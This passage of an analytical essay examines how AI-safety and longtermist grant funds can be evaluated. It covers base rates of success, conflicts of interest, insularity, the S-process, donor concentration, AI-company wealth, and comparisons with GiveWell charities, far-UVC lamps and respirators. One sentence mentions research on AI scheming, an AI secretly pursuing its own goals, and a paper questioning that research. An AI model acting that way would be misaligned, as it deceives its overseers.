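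These verdicts are now of little use to donors. Giving What We Can named re-evaluating both funds as a priority in *GWWC's 2025 evaluations of evaluators*, but in 2026 both announced that they were closing. In *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund*, Giving What We Can says it approached eight possible replacements and found only one, Longview's Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund, that was available and ready for evaluation. It aimed to have a result by December 2026. In *Effective Altruism Funds*, it says that the 2023 verdict doesn't carry over to the Transformative AI Fund, which has new managers and a different remit. Giving What We Can will probably evaluate that fund in early 2027. Until then, it will hold back at least some of the donations it has received since October, and it accepts that it may not find any fund to rely on.

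A new name can also make a grantmaker's record harder to follow. EA Funds' *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* says the old fund's track record mostly reflects "particular people's judgement". Some of those people now make grants elsewhere, so a reviewer should record who argued for each grant as well as which fund paid for it.

### What a list of failures can prove

If a fund expects one grant in 20 to succeed and makes 820 grants, it should have about 41 successes and 779 failures. A list of a hundred disappointing grants would therefore not show that anything had gone wrong. A list of successes would prove just as little, because a much worse fund, with a success rate of one in 100, would still have about eight.

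A random sample tells us more, but it has to be large. The chance that *n* grants include no success is 0.95ⁿ. To have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one success, a reviewer needs

0.95ⁿ ≤ 0.05, or *n* ≥ 59.

The table compares the two funds, starting with a sample the size of Sempere's.

| Grants reviewed | Chance of at least one success if 1 in 20 succeeds | If 1 in 100 succeeds |
|---|---|---|
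| 23 | 69% | 21% |
| 59 | 95% | 45% |
| 200 | Over 99.9% | 87% |

A single success therefore doesn't show that a fund is good, because the worse fund has nearly an even chance of at least one success in 59 grants. Counting successes works better. If a reviewer looks at 200 grants and requires at least five successes, the better fund will fail about 3 percent of the time and the worse one will pass about 5 percent of the time.

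Scoring mistakes matter a lot when successes are rare. If the reviewer scores one in 20 failures as a success, a sample of 100 grants from the better fund will contain about five real successes and five false ones.

All of this is consistent with Sempere's 48 percent, because he counted projects that went at least as well as expected, a much lower standard than a hit. One of the Long-Term Future Fund's managers put its average grant at about $40,000. Twenty such grants cost $800,000, so if one in 20 succeeds, that one has to do as much good as $800,000 would have done elsewhere.

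### Defining success in advance

EA Funds expects most of the Transformative AI Fund's grants to achieve little or nothing, with an occasional "home run" to make up for the rest. This may be a sensible way to fund new projects, but unless someone defines a home run, the fund can dismiss every failure as expected and call any popular video a success. One critic of the video game grant complained of an environment where "nothing can be a mistake", and asked how such a fund could learn from its mistakes.

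A useful definition of success includes an event, a number and a date. For example, a fund could predict that within four years, at least five of its first 200 grants will have led to a safety method that two leading AI companies use or a rule that a government adopts. Outsiders could check this prediction, and everyone would know beforehand that four successes would be too few. The fund would still have to show that the grants contributed to those events and that the events lowered the risk.

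The Transformative AI Fund has promised quarterly reports that will include an assessment of impact, and it has asked donors to judge it by them. The first is due before the end of 2026. Three months is long enough to see whether grantees have started work but much too short to count home runs. The first report would be a good place to define what counts as a home run.

A reasonable objection to fixing targets early is that funders would choose more modest research if every grant had to show quick results. The AI safety researcher Dan Braun argues that ambitious proposals typically lack good short-term milestones, which makes them very hard to evaluate. Setting the target for the whole portfolio avoids most of this problem, because the portfolio can meet its target even if any one project fails. An ambitious researcher can also say at the start what finding would make them abandon the idea.

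### Why there is no GiveWell for these grants

Habryka was also the commenter who begged donors not to expect rigour like GiveWell's. He said anyone who claimed to offer it was lying, and that donors who wanted it should stick to global health charities. He still thought those charities would probably have less impact by multiple orders of magnitude. His frankness is helpful, but donors have to take that comparison largely on trust.

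GiveWell also relies on subjective judgment, though less heavily, since it has controlled trials to start from. In 2023 Giving What We Can found that such judgment played a noteworthy part in GiveWell's work, especially when GiveWell compared saving lives with improving them.

Another of the fund's managers said the fund couldn't study each grant as closely as GiveWell did because GiveWell's average grant was over $5 million, more than a hundred times the fund's. This is a good reason not to write a long report on every $40,000 grant, but a fund that gave away nearly $35 million could have paid for a careful review of a sample. One commenter suggested spending 2 percent of the money on outside evaluation, which would have come to about $700,000. The fund did commission some retrospective work, but a manager said the results were unsatisfactory.

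People who discussed the problem in *Why isn't there a charity evaluator for longtermist projects?* offered other explanations. A few large funders supply most of the money, so there has been less demand for public advice. Strong organizations would probably find funding anyway. The people best able to judge them often prefer to work in the field or for a large funder, and many are friendly with the people they would have to criticize. The field also changes quickly, and its members disagree about basic assumptions, especially on AI.

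One contributor argued that nobody can do better than judge people's track records and reasoning. A biosecurity researcher replied that the early steps of a project can provide solid feedback. For example, a group that looks for new pandemics in genetic sequencing data can test how well it detects known viruses. The first contributor answered that estimating how much this reduces risk still takes guesswork, such as how likely the next catastrophic pandemic is to come from a known virus. An evaluator could therefore compare two virus detection groups fairly well, but would struggle to compare either with an AI policy group.

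Another contributor to the discussion made estimates anyway, in "microdooms", or one-in-a-million reductions in the probability of an AI catastrophe. A campaign with a 4 percent chance of passing a law that would lower the risk by 1 percentage point scored 400. A year of research by an average MATS scholar scored 1.6. The contributor called both estimates terrible but better than nothing, and warned that a badly written law could do harm. If the law raised the risk by 5 percentage points, the campaign would score minus 2,000, so an evaluator who relied on the first score could recommend the most harmful project on the list.

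A few people have tried to do this checking on their own. A writer known as Larks reviewed AI safety charities for years but stopped in 2021. Larks described it as a huge amount of "somewhat painful work" and never knew how many people it helped. *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?* (Trazzi, 2025) notes that even those reviews had no concrete measures of impact.

*‘GiveWell for AI Safety’* describes about 20 hours of work in which its author found 13 nonprofits working on the safety of superintelligent AI. Six were openly seeking donations, but the author couldn't rank them. Donors also worried that a group still looking for money might already have been turned down by funders who knew more about it. The author wanted Open Philanthropy and Longview to publish more of their reasoning, which could help donors tell whether the large funders had rejected a group or it had never applied.

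In *We're building grantmaking.ai*, Brooks (2026) announced a public database of projects that need money, calling it "Crunchbase meets GiveWell for AI safety" (Crunchbase is a directory of start-up companies). The database could make projects easier to find and compare, but finding out what past grants achieved is a separate task.

### What a donor can still check

A donor who can't find out how much a fund has reduced catastrophic risk can still check whether it does the more ordinary parts of its job well.

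| Check | What to ask | What would count against the fund |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery | Did grantees produce what they promised, or explain why they changed course? | Many missing products that only needed time and ordinary skill |
| Use by others | Who has adopted the work, built on it or paid for more of it? | The only users are people the fund also supports |
| Forecasts | Did events the fund called 60 percent likely happen about 60 percent of the time? | The fund made no forecasts, or scored only the successful grants |
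| Money returned | How much did grantees give back, and why? | Failed projects kept spending long after they had stalled |
| Money refused | What happened to the projects the fund rejected? | They did as well as the ones it paid for |

Forecasts are especially useful because donors can compare them with results to see whether a fund's confidence is justified, long before anyone knows how its grants affected catastrophic risk. If a fund gives each of 40 projects a 60 percent chance of meeting its goal, about 24 should succeed. If only 12 do, bad luck is a very unlikely explanation, and donors should be sceptical of the fund's other estimates too.

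Returned money is harder to interpret, because it means both that some projects failed and that the grantees were honest about it. One manager of the Long-Term Future Fund said that grantees often asked about giving money back when they felt they had underperformed or wanted to stop early. A fund could publish the total returned each year and the reasons, without naming the grantees.

Rejected projects are the best test of a fund's judgment, and they also show whether its money was needed. If another funder paid for a rejected project and it went well, the first fund may have been wrong about the project's quality but right that the project didn't need its money.

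Much of this information would be easy to collect. One commenter on the video game grant suggested emailing grantees their original applications, asking how well they had met their aims, and checking a random sample of the answers. The Long-Term Future Fund already required progress reports every six months, so an outside reviewer with access to its files could start with those.

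## Checking whether the money stays within a small circle

If only a fund's other grantees use a grantee's work, the money may be staying within a small circle. Jacobin makes this complaint about effective altruism as a whole. A donor can use four kinds of evidence to check whether it applies to a particular fund.

| Check | What to count | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses | Grantmakers who have worked outside the movement | Few outsiders know the subject |
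| Who is chosen | Acceptance rates for applicants the grantmakers know and for strangers | Well-connected applicants may be better |
| Who reviews the work | Papers that someone with no tie to the funder has checked | Journals are slow |
| Where the money comes from | The largest donor's share, and how the donors got rich | Somebody has to be first to fund a new field |

If a fund accepts 60 percent of the applicants its managers know and 30 percent of strangers, the managers may be favouring their friends, or their friends may be better applicants. Economists who study discrimination distinguish between such explanations by comparing the weakest people accepted from each group. If managers demand more of strangers, the strangers they barely accept should go on to do better work than the friends they barely accept. A fund that keeps its scores and follows up its grantees could run this test.

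### How a committee fund chooses

At the Long-Term Future Fund, one manager investigated each application and proposed an amount. The other managers could add their own votes and amounts to a shared spreadsheet. The chair and the director of EA Funds then reviewed the grant size. Bergal, Zhang and colleagues (2023) reported that the fund accepted 37 percent of all applications and 50 percent of those that passed an initial screening, so managers must have rejected about a quarter of applications at the screening.

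In practice, one person often made the decision. The part-time managers could rarely spend more than an hour on a grant between them, and usually only one or two people on the team knew enough to judge it. The workload also grew. According to *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund*, five managers handled about 50 applications in each of three rounds a year in 2020. By early 2023, the fund had four permanent managers and was receiving 90 applications a month, roughly seven times the 2020 rate.

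Managers often knew the applicants. *Request for Feedback*, a draft policy that the fund published for comment, set out what managers should do in those cases.

| Manager's tie to the applicant | Draft rule |
|---|---|
| Partner now or within the past year, or close family | Leave the decision |
| Housemate, or a serious relationship that ended over a year ago | Tell the other managers, and tell the public if the manager still votes and the grant goes ahead |
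| Close friend, or collaborator on a significant project | Disclose, but may vote |
| Ordinary friend | Nothing required |

Some commenters found this too lax, and one thought a close friendship or an active collaboration should always keep a manager out of the decision. The drafter replied that the manager with the conflict was often the only one who understood the project. If that manager stepped aside, the others would either miss a good grant or take their colleague's word for it, in which case their votes would hide whose judgment it was. Another commenter answered that a manager who gives up a vote can still supply information, and that the others would have to examine the grant more carefully.

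The fund did roughly that with Adam Shimi's grant. According to a recusal note in the Long-Term Future Fund's report, Shimi's collaborator Hubinger stayed out of the final discussion and the vote. Adam Gleave, who evaluated the application, was wary of paying people to do research alone, and he listed Hubinger's hour or so of mentoring a week among the reasons to make an exception. The relationship therefore helped Shimi even though Hubinger had no vote. Gleave was right to count it, because a lone researcher with a mentor is more likely to succeed. But an equally able applicant without such a connection would have had a weaker application, so a fund can stay insular even if nobody on it favours a friend.

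Recusals can also leave a small committee with few people to decide a grant. In the same round, Gleave and Habryka both recused themselves from a $5,280 grant for a podcast about AI risk, so Bergal was the only permanent manager left to decide it with the temporary managers.

The best evidence on this trade-off comes from medical research. In *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (2017), the economist Danielle Li found that reviewers at the US National Institutes of Health were both better informed and more biased about proposals in their own area. On balance, their expertise improved decisions slightly more than their bias harmed them. This partly supports the drafter, but the reviewers were judging scientific rivals and colleagues, so Li's result is weak evidence about people judging their housemates.

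### Regranting

Each regrantor decides alone how to spend a budget. They find a project and write up their reasons for supporting it, and the platform makes some basic checks before it pays. Manifund asks regrantors to state any conflicts of interest, but no committee takes over the decision if they have one. Disclosure is therefore the main protection, and it works only if someone with the power to take the budget away reads it.

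A regrantor with unusual contacts can fund people whom no committee would meet. A funder can therefore widen the circle by choosing regrantors who don't know one another. If it chooses its friends, regranting will make the problem worse, because no one else has to agree to the grants they make.

### The S-process

The Survival and Flourishing Fund uses a more elaborate method called the S-process (the S stands for "simulation"). The steps below come from the fund's 2026 rules, its 2025 results and one recommender's account of an earlier round.

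1. An applicant fills in a form that also requests an early payment, called a speculation grant. "Speculators", whom Tallinn or an adviser to the fund has chosen, decide who gets one. Over 95 percent of the applications that past rounds evaluated had received one.
2. The organizers and the funder invite a group of recommenders to assess the applications.
3. The recommenders declare their conflicts of interest. In the earlier round they voted on each one. A recommender with a conflict could answer questions about the applicant but couldn't direct money to it.
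4. For each applicant, a recommender estimates how much good the first dollar would do, how many dollars would be useful at all, and how the value falls in between. Recommenders have to skim every eligible application but needn't study them all.
5. They meet to discuss their disagreements and revise their numbers.
6. The software allocates the money in small steps. In the earlier round, the recommenders' simulated selves took turns giving $1,000 to whichever applicant each thought would use it best.
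7. The funder decides how much to entrust to each recommender, and in 2025 could adjust the final amounts.

Suppose a recommender has $320,000 and likes two projects. The first dollar to project A would do 10 units of good, and the value falls steadily to zero at $200,000. Project B starts at 6 units and reaches zero at $600,000. The software keeps paying until the next dollar would do equal good at both. If *a* and *b* are the two grants in thousands of dollars,

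10 × (1 − *a*/200) = 6 × (1 − *b*/600), where *a* + *b* = 320.

Project B has a weaker start than project A but gets $200,000 to A's $120,000, because it can use more money. This gives applicants a reason to ask for a lot, and insiders are more likely to know this.

An applicant also needs only one enthusiastic recommender. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* lists twelve recommenders, three of them anonymous, in a main group of six and two specialist groups of three, one focused on freedom and the other on fairness. Of its 88 recommendations, 33 had support from only one group. This helps unconventional outsiders, who may appeal to only one recommender, but it would help a recommender's friends just as much.

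The largest conflict in that round seems to have been handled properly. The main group included Nate Soares and Malo Bourgon, who run the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Of the $1.6 million recommended for the institute, 97 percent came from the freedom group and only $46,000 from the main group, as one would expect if the two men stood aside.

The round also suggests that inviting new people isn't enough to widen the circle. The fairness group included the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh and the AI policy researcher Irene Solaiman. The fund had expected each specialist group to direct $2–4 million, but the fairness group directed $1.8 million and the freedom group $14 million, or 41 percent of the total. The fairness group's members may have seen fewer applications they liked, but Tallinn also decides how far to defer to each recommender, so new recommenders have little effect if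 he doesn't trust them with money.

Some outsiders may never reach a panel. *SFF is very suboptimal* argues that people with promising projects don't apply because the application is exceptionally long, the wait is five months and the process runs only once a year. In 2026 SFF added separate rounds for climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement, partly to reach groups it hadn't supported before.

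### Who chooses and who is chosen

A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum looked up the backgrounds of people who made AI safety grants at five funders: Open Philanthropy (since renamed), Longview, Macroscopic, the Long-Term Future Fund and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The critic found nobody who had made grants at a traditional foundation. The people with the closest experience were a former chief fundraiser, three who had spent a few years at ordinary nonprofits, and two who had briefly held unrelated jobs at charities.

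This census relied on LinkedIn profiles and official biographies, which can leave jobs out, and the critic had run an advocacy group that needed such funders' money. The census also doesn't show whether grantmakers from elsewhere would choose better. The critic argues that AI policy funders get almost no feedback on their results, so they should borrow methods from grantmakers who do. The critic had spent five years helping about 30 American counties score applications for homelessness grants, with points for results such as enrolling clients in health insurance. Alignment research has no comparable result to score, but a fund could still write down its criteria and make its staff explain any exceptions, which is most of what the critic wanted.

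Someone speaking for the fund wrote, in the discussion of Bergal and colleagues' report, that almost all its grantees were "enmeshed" with the effective altruist, longtermist or existential risk community. The recommender who described the earlier S-process round, and who isn't an effective altruist, reported that most of the round's $9.6 million went to organizations with effective altruist branding.

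The funds also share people. Habryka helped run the Long-Term Future Fund, served as a recommender in that same S-process round, and leads Lightcone, one of the recipients. The rules kept recommenders from directing money to their own organizations. But an applicant who failed to convince Habryka at one fund could be evaluated by him again at another, so counting funders overstates how many independent chances an outsider has.

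Complaints about missing expertise are harder to assess. One person who had worked on airborne disease was astonished at how little the movement knew about the subject, given how much it talked about pandemics. The critic blamed a habit of consulting people who share the movement's values instead of the leading experts. A representative of the Long-Term Future Fund asked for examples of bad grants or wrongly rejected applications, but the critic preferred to give them in private. A concerned donor could ask a fund which specialists in ventilation or virus transmission it consulted on its last ten pandemic grants.

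### Who checks the work

Much AI safety research appears online without formal peer review. This alone isn't a sign of insularity, because machine learning researchers of every kind now rely on preprints. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* describes a more specific problem, which is that the people who respond to the work mostly know its authors already. To join the Alignment Forum, a selective offshoot of LessWrong, a researcher has to win the trust of existing members, and a job in alignment isn't enough. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, reported that one of three usual reasons researchers outside universities don't publish in ordinary venues was that everyone they wanted to talk to was already working with them.

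Specialists in language processing complain that newcomers to interpretability keep rediscovering existing methods, so donors sometimes pay for the same discovery twice. A small circle can also distort judgment. Transformer cites a paper that compares research on scheming, in which an AI secretly pursues its own goals, with the ape-language studies of fifty years ago. Its authors worry that a small, overlapping group who already expected dangerous AI wrote most of the scheming papers and may be reading too much into what the models do. They want stricter standards because they take the risk seriously.

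Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, so the circle does pay for some criticism of itself.

The best-known attack from within the field is *Democratising Risk* (2021), by Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp. They argued that a "techno-utopian approach" dominated the study of existential risk. This approach combines longtermism with the belief that humanity should aim for a vast, technologically advanced future. Cremer and Kemp objected that these values don't represent those of the wider public, that key definitions are vague, and that researchers neglect established methods of risk assessment. They wanted the field to study what could cause a catastrophe separately from why extinction would be bad. They also wanted more diverse researchers and more democratic control over policy.

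Cremer wrote afterwards that the two had lost friends and collaborators in arguments over the paper, including over whether funders would stop supporting them and their institutions. That doesn't prove any funder would have withdrawn support. But critics who fear losing funding will keep quiet, so funders will hear less disagreement than there is.

Grantmakers can find it hard to check the work too. Habryka recommended $100,000 for Vanessa Kosoy's mathematical research on alignment after engaging with relatively little of it. He hadn't found anyone who could explain it straightforwardly, so he relied largely on good references and Kosoy's contributions to other discussions. An outside mathematician could have checked the proofs for a small fraction of the grant, but judging whether they matter for AI safety would have required someone from the field.

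### Why there are few outsiders

Funders have a reasonable answer to some of this. Krueger recalls that until quite recently most academics considered alignment "very fringe", so there weren't many outsiders to choose from. The small size of the field also explains some of the friendships. But this answer is becoming less convincing, since applications to MATS have risen about twentyfold in three years.

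Knowing people also saves time. Alex Altair, who was choosing a new research team, told Transformer that it was much easier to take someone he knew than to vet a stranger from the internet. The Long-Term Future Fund had the same difficulty with a $72,827 grant it made for a workshop in Japan, which would bring about 20 Japanese AI researchers and entrepreneurs together with alignment researchers from Britain and the United States. Caleb Parikh, who evaluated the grant, felt good about the British and American guests. He found the Japanese guests harder to judge because he didn't know the field there, but he still recommended the grant.

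Shared aims matter most when a grant pays for training, because the grantee can use the skills for anything afterwards. Bergal didn't know Toby Bonvoisin when he applied for $18,000 towards a doctorate on how viruses spread in hospitals. She called him to ask about his motives and plans, decided that he would probably go on to work on long-term risks, and supported the grant. A phone call is a quick way to vet a stranger, but it still selects for people who give the answers a longtermist hopes to hear.

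Agreement on research methods is less important, and the fund sometimes made grants without it. Habryka approved $220,000 for the alignment researcher Alexander Turner despite strong doubts about his approach, partly because Turner's results had shown that those doubts were at least partly wrong.

Some outsiders don't apply, but a fund can try to reach them by advertising, shortening its forms and supporting people who will recruit outside its usual circle. When the Long-Term Future Fund backed Krueger's laboratory, then at Cambridge, in 2021, Gleave hoped the laboratory would attract AI researchers with no connection to effective altruism. He said that by relying on that one community, the field was failing to use a much larger pool of talent.

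### When a large donor fails

Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund started in February 2022 and had committed more than $130 million by the end of June. In November customers rushed to withdraw their money from FTX, and the company couldn't pay them. The fund's staff resigned on November 10, warning that it probably couldn't honour many grants, and FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day. Recipients also couldn't be sure of keeping money they already had. Effective Ventures, the charity that housed the Long-Term Future Fund, later agreed to return about $27 million it had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022.

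The damage spread to projects that Bankman-Fried had never funded. With less money in the whole field, the Long-Term Future Fund raised its standards at the end of 2022. Bergal and colleagues calculated that the new standard would have ruled out 28 percent of the grants the fund had made earlier that year. By July 2023 the fund had less than $1 million in reserve, about one month's spending, and had put on hold about the weakest 40 percent of the applications it wanted to support. One person who applied in April had still heard nothing four months later, after sending two emails.

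The fund also depended on Open Philanthropy, which supplied about 45 percent of its money in 2022 and employed the fund's chair, Bergal. She planned to step down that autumn, and the fund set out to become more independent. As a transitional measure, Open Philanthropy promised two dollars for every dollar from small donors, up to $3.5 million. Two-thirds of the money raised this way would therefore come from Open Philanthropy, which was at odds with the aim of independence, though the fund might well have shrunk without the match.

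Economists measure this kind of concentration by squaring each funder's share of the total, adding up the squares and dividing 1 by the result. Four equal funders would score 4. The AI safety funders listed earlier score about 1.8 for 2025, when Coefficient Giving supplied 72 percent of the money. Based on their forecasts for 2026, they score about 3. Even 3 overstates how spread out the funding is, because many of the newer donors will gain or lose money at the same time.

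### Money from AI companies

Much of the new money comes from AI. Berger told the news site Semafor that AI wealth could add around $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, four or five times what the Gates Foundation spends. According to Stan, Berger said this projection depends on both Anthropic and OpenAI going public. The $40 billion covers every cause, so only part would go to catastrophic risk. Pirate Wires' *Meet Effective Altruism's New Kingmakers* (2026), a hostile account, puts the shares already pledged to charity at well over $100 billion if the companies go public above their latest valuations.

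Anthropic's share offering makes this wealth easier to spend, but the amount still depends on the share price. If AI shares make up 60 percent of a foundation's assets and lose half their value, the foundation loses 30 percent of its money, and other donors to the field will probably cut back too. Stan also concludes that independent scrutiny of AI companies is coming to depend on what those companies are worth.

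A serious argument for keeping the shares is that they will be worth most if AI advances quickly, which is when safety work will be needed most. Someone who fears that future and swaps the shares for government bonds will have less money if it happens.

A foundation that owns shares in AI companies has a conflict of interest when it funds efforts to regulate them. Suppose it holds $6 billion in shares and pays $5 million for a campaign for regulation. If the campaign succeeds and the shares fall by 10 percent, the foundation loses $600 million, 120 times what it spent. Its staff may not care about the loss, but a sceptic has good reason to ask whether they do.

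Personal ties add to the suspicion. Tallinn and Moskovitz both invested in Anthropic in 2021. Karnofsky, who used to run Open Philanthropy, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and joined the company in 2025. The industry also supports some research more directly. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* describes a fund of more than $10 million backed by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and philanthropists including Tallinn. An outside institute ran the fund at first, but the Forum, which is the companies' own association, now announces the grants.

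*Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* (Williams, 2026) argues that the movement has grown too close to AI companies and too willing to hand the future over to AI, and that humanists should take the lead instead. If Williams is right, we would expect funders with AI shares to avoid groups that threaten the companies' profits. Tallinn's giving is evidence against this. In 2025 the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $1.6 million of his money for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence, and $371,000 for AI Lab Watch, which monitors AI companies' safety practices. Employees don't always follow their financial interests either. In July 2026 more than 1,200 people at OpenAI and Anthropic signed a statement urging the White House to slow their companies down.

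A weaker version of Williams's argument is still plausible. Funders may sincerely want to restrain the industry and still find it easier to believe that a company full of their friends is the responsible one. Researchers could test this by comparing the share of applications a funder approves from critics of Anthropic with the share it approves from critics of OpenAI or Meta.

### Remedies and their costs

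| Problem | What would reduce it | What it would cost |
|---|---|---|
| Grantmakers with similar careers | Hire some from traditional foundations and publish the criteria for grants | Time to learn the subject, and a bias towards projects that fit the criteria |
| Grantees the managers already know | Set aside part of the budget for strangers | Some weaker grants |
| Conflicts of interest | Let the conflicted manager give evidence, and bring in someone else to vote | Slower decisions and less privacy |
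| Research that only insiders check | Pay outside specialists, including known sceptics | Fees and delay |
| Dependence on one donor | Keep a year's spending in reserve and ask for commitments lasting several years | Good projects that have to wait while the money sits idle |
| Dependence on AI shares | Sell some of them, or let independent trustees decide on grants that affect the companies | Lost gains, or less control for the donor |

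Outside review is affordable even for small grants. The Long-Term Future Fund's average grant in 2022 and early 2023 was about $37,000, so two reviewers at $500 each would have added less than 3 percent to the cost. Applicants would worry more about delay, since the fund's median response time was 29 days and a reviewer with another job might take that long just to finish the review.

Matching is another way to bring in new donors. More than a quarter of the money that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in 2025 was conditional on recipients raising money from others. This protects a group against the loss of its main funder, but it favours groups that already know other rich donors, so it could reduce dependence on Tallinn while still excluding groups without those connections.

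The most direct way to test whether a fund is too insular would be to set aside, say, 10 percent of its money for good applicants whom none of its managers or their close colleagues know. If those grants are half as useful as the rest, the fund loses 5 percent of its impact, and its managers learn that their usual contacts really are better. The fund loses almost no impact if the grants are just as useful, and the managers learn that they have been overlooking people they should have funded.

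## Choosing between research and direct spending

Critics who want the money spent directly may want it to go to health programmes that save lives now, such as bed nets and vaccines, or to equipment and services that make a catastrophe less likely or less deadly. Health programmes are an alternative to everything that long-term risk funders do, whereas protective equipment and services are an alternative only to their research. A doctoral grant could therefore be a better use of money than bed nets but a worse one than a stockpile of respirators.

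### The break-even test

GiveWell's estimates of the cost of saving a life provide a benchmark for research grants to beat. For grants from 2022 to 2024, GiveWell (2021, updated November 2025) estimates that saving a life cost an average of $3,500 with vitamin A supplements, $4,000 with malaria medicine, $4,500 with incentives to vaccinate infants and $5,500 with bed nets. GiveWell (2026) also expects the $427 million it directed in 2025 to save 86,000 lives, or about $5,000 per life, although some of the money went to programmes with other aims. The calculations below use $5,000.

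A research grant matches those programmes if it cuts the probability of a catastrophe by at least

grant ÷ (cost of saving a life × deaths in the catastrophe).

A $150,000 grant would save 30 lives if spent on health programmes. To save as many lives in expectation by reducing the risk of a catastrophe that would kill 800 million people, the grant would have to cut the probability of that catastrophe by 30 ÷ 800 million, or about 3.8 in 100 million.

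The hypothetical doctoral grant passes this test by a factor of four on the first set of guesses, which gave a risk reduction of 1.5 in 10 million. On the cautious set, which divides each of the five guesses by three, it falls short by a factor of about 60. Comparing the grant with vitamin A instead of bed nets changes the result by a factor of only 1.6.

A funder who can't choose between the two sets of guesses can still work out that the optimistic set needs about a 25 percent chance of being right for the grant to match health programmes. A one-in-four chance that the grant saves 120 lives in expectation is worth the 30 lives those programmes would save. If those are the only two possibilities, the funder and the critic disagree about whether the optimistic set's chance is above or below 25 percent, and they can argue about each guess separately.

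The test is easier to apply to a whole programme. Coefficient Giving expects to commit more than $1 billion to AI safety in 2026. At $5,000 per life, $1 billion would save 200,000 lives. To match that, the spending has to cut the probability of the catastrophe that would kill 800 million people by 0.025 percentage points. Someone who puts the probability at 10 percent would have to believe that a year's spending lowers it to 9.975 percent.

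Failing the test is more informative than passing it, because a pass is only as reliable as the probabilities used. If a grant falls short even on the applicant's own numbers, a donor who counts only deaths among people alive today should buy the nets, though a donor who also counts future generations might still make the grant. The test also leaves out illness, poverty and the harm a catastrophe does to survivors, and it treats saving 30 lives with near certainty as equal to a tiny chance of saving 800 million. Donors who want to be fairly sure of doing some good can reasonably prefer the nets.

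The cost of saving a life can also change. In March 2024 GiveWell funded malaria medicine in the Nigerian state of Borno at about $3,500 per life saved and in Togo at $6,500. GiveWell funds the cheapest opportunities first, so it expects the cost to rise, perhaps quickly if it receives a lot more money. At $10,000 per life, a research grant would break even with half the risk reduction it would need at $5,000.

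### Coefficient Giving's $4.5 billion

Coefficient Giving planned to give $175 million to GiveWell's recommendations in 2026 (*Allocating $175M to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2026*, 2025). In July 2026 it raised that to $1 billion, calling the increase a one-off surge. On November 30 it committed another $1.5 billion for GiveWell's core grantmaking in 2027 and $2 billion for malaria over 2027 and 2028 (Reid, *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*, 2026). The total for 2026 to 2028 is $4.5 billion, which would save 900,000 lives if the cost per life saved stayed at $5,000.

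One funder can evidently support both research and direct spending. Davis's figures for 2025 showed more than three times as much money for long-term risk as for global health. For 2026, Coefficient Giving's commitment to GiveWell's recommendations is close to what it expects to commit to AI safety. The money takes time to spend. By November 30, Coefficient Giving had funded 30 of GiveWell's recommended grants that year, worth a total of $373.4 million. One of them, for $62.6 million, pays Malaria Consortium to distribute more than 16 million nets in Nigeria.

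Some of the financial return on risk spending may also go to global health. According to the Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026), Coefficient Giving will give the foundation any shares it receives from investing in AI and biosecurity companies, to keep its AI policy work independent of the companies it funds.

These commitments don't show that the split between the two causes is right. Coefficient Giving still has to decide which cause would do more good with the next million dollars, and a smaller donor who can afford to fund only one has to make the same choice.

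### Far-ultraviolet lamps

Ordinary germ-killing ultraviolet light can burn skin and eyes, so hospitals use it in empty rooms or shine it across the air near the ceiling. Far-ultraviolet light (far-UVC), usually at a wavelength of 222 nanometres, barely gets through the outer layer of skin, so far-UVC lamps can run while people are in the room. In 2022 Ewan Eadie and colleagues released bacteria continuously into a room-sized chamber and found that the lamps cut the number of airborne bacteria by about 98 percent within minutes.

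Companies already sell the lamps for several hundred to several thousand dollars each. At an illustrative price of $1,000, putting two in each of a million rooms would cost $2 billion, excluding installation.

Cleaner air in one room may not prevent many infections, because people also meet elsewhere. Around 1940 William Wells put ordinary ultraviolet lamps in schools near Philadelphia, and fewer children caught measles. Later school trials were less successful, probably because children infected each other in places without lamps, such as school buses. In 2025 Andrew Shoubridge and colleagues published a trial of ordinary ultraviolet units in Australian care homes. The main result was not statistically significant, but a secondary analysis suggested about 12 percent fewer respiratory infections.

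The most useful research now would be a trial that counts infections in buildings with and without far-UVC. Researchers also need to study long-term exposure and the ozone that the lamps produce. A related trial is starting in Canada, according to CHAIR, a coalition that works on hospital infections. Its *Canadian Hospitals Prepare to Test the Final Step in Engineered Infection Prevention* (2026) announces plans to use a device to disinfect air near the ceiling throughout hospitals in Winnipeg and British Columbia, partly to see whether it reduces respiratory illness.

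Open Philanthropy supported Blueprint Biosecurity, a nonprofit that works on far-UVC and better protective equipment. The US government is funding research too, spending $150 million on technology for clean indoor air, according to SEJ's *Buildings May Soon Have ‘Immune Systems’ That Fight Airborne Disease* (2026). A donor should therefore look for a study that this money doesn't cover.

### Stockpiles of protective equipment

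A reusable rubber respirator costs roughly $30 and lasts for years if the wearer changes the filters. Buying one for each of 50 million essential workers would cost $1.5 billion, plus storage, spare filters and fitting. Manufacturers could fill such an order with existing designs.

Laboratory tests leave little doubt that a well-fitted respirator filters out most airborne particles, but people have to wear it properly. In a 2019 trial among American health workers, Lewis Radonovich and colleagues compared N95 respirators, which are disposable and filter at least 95 percent of particles, with ordinary medical masks and found no significant difference in flu infections. The workers wore either kind only near patients, so the result is weak evidence about people who would wear respirators all day in a much deadlier pandemic. Researchers still have to find out which designs workers will tolerate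 for a full shift and can fit without an expert.

Someone also has to maintain the stockpile. The US government handed out much of its N95 supply during the 2009 flu pandemic and didn't fully replace it. When COVID-19 arrived, some states received expired masks.

According to Longterm Wiki, Coefficient Giving's biosecurity fund had made more than 140 grants worth over $260 million by March 2026, and respiratory protection was one of its main interests. That total doesn't show how much went to respirators, or how much of that paid for equipment rather than research.

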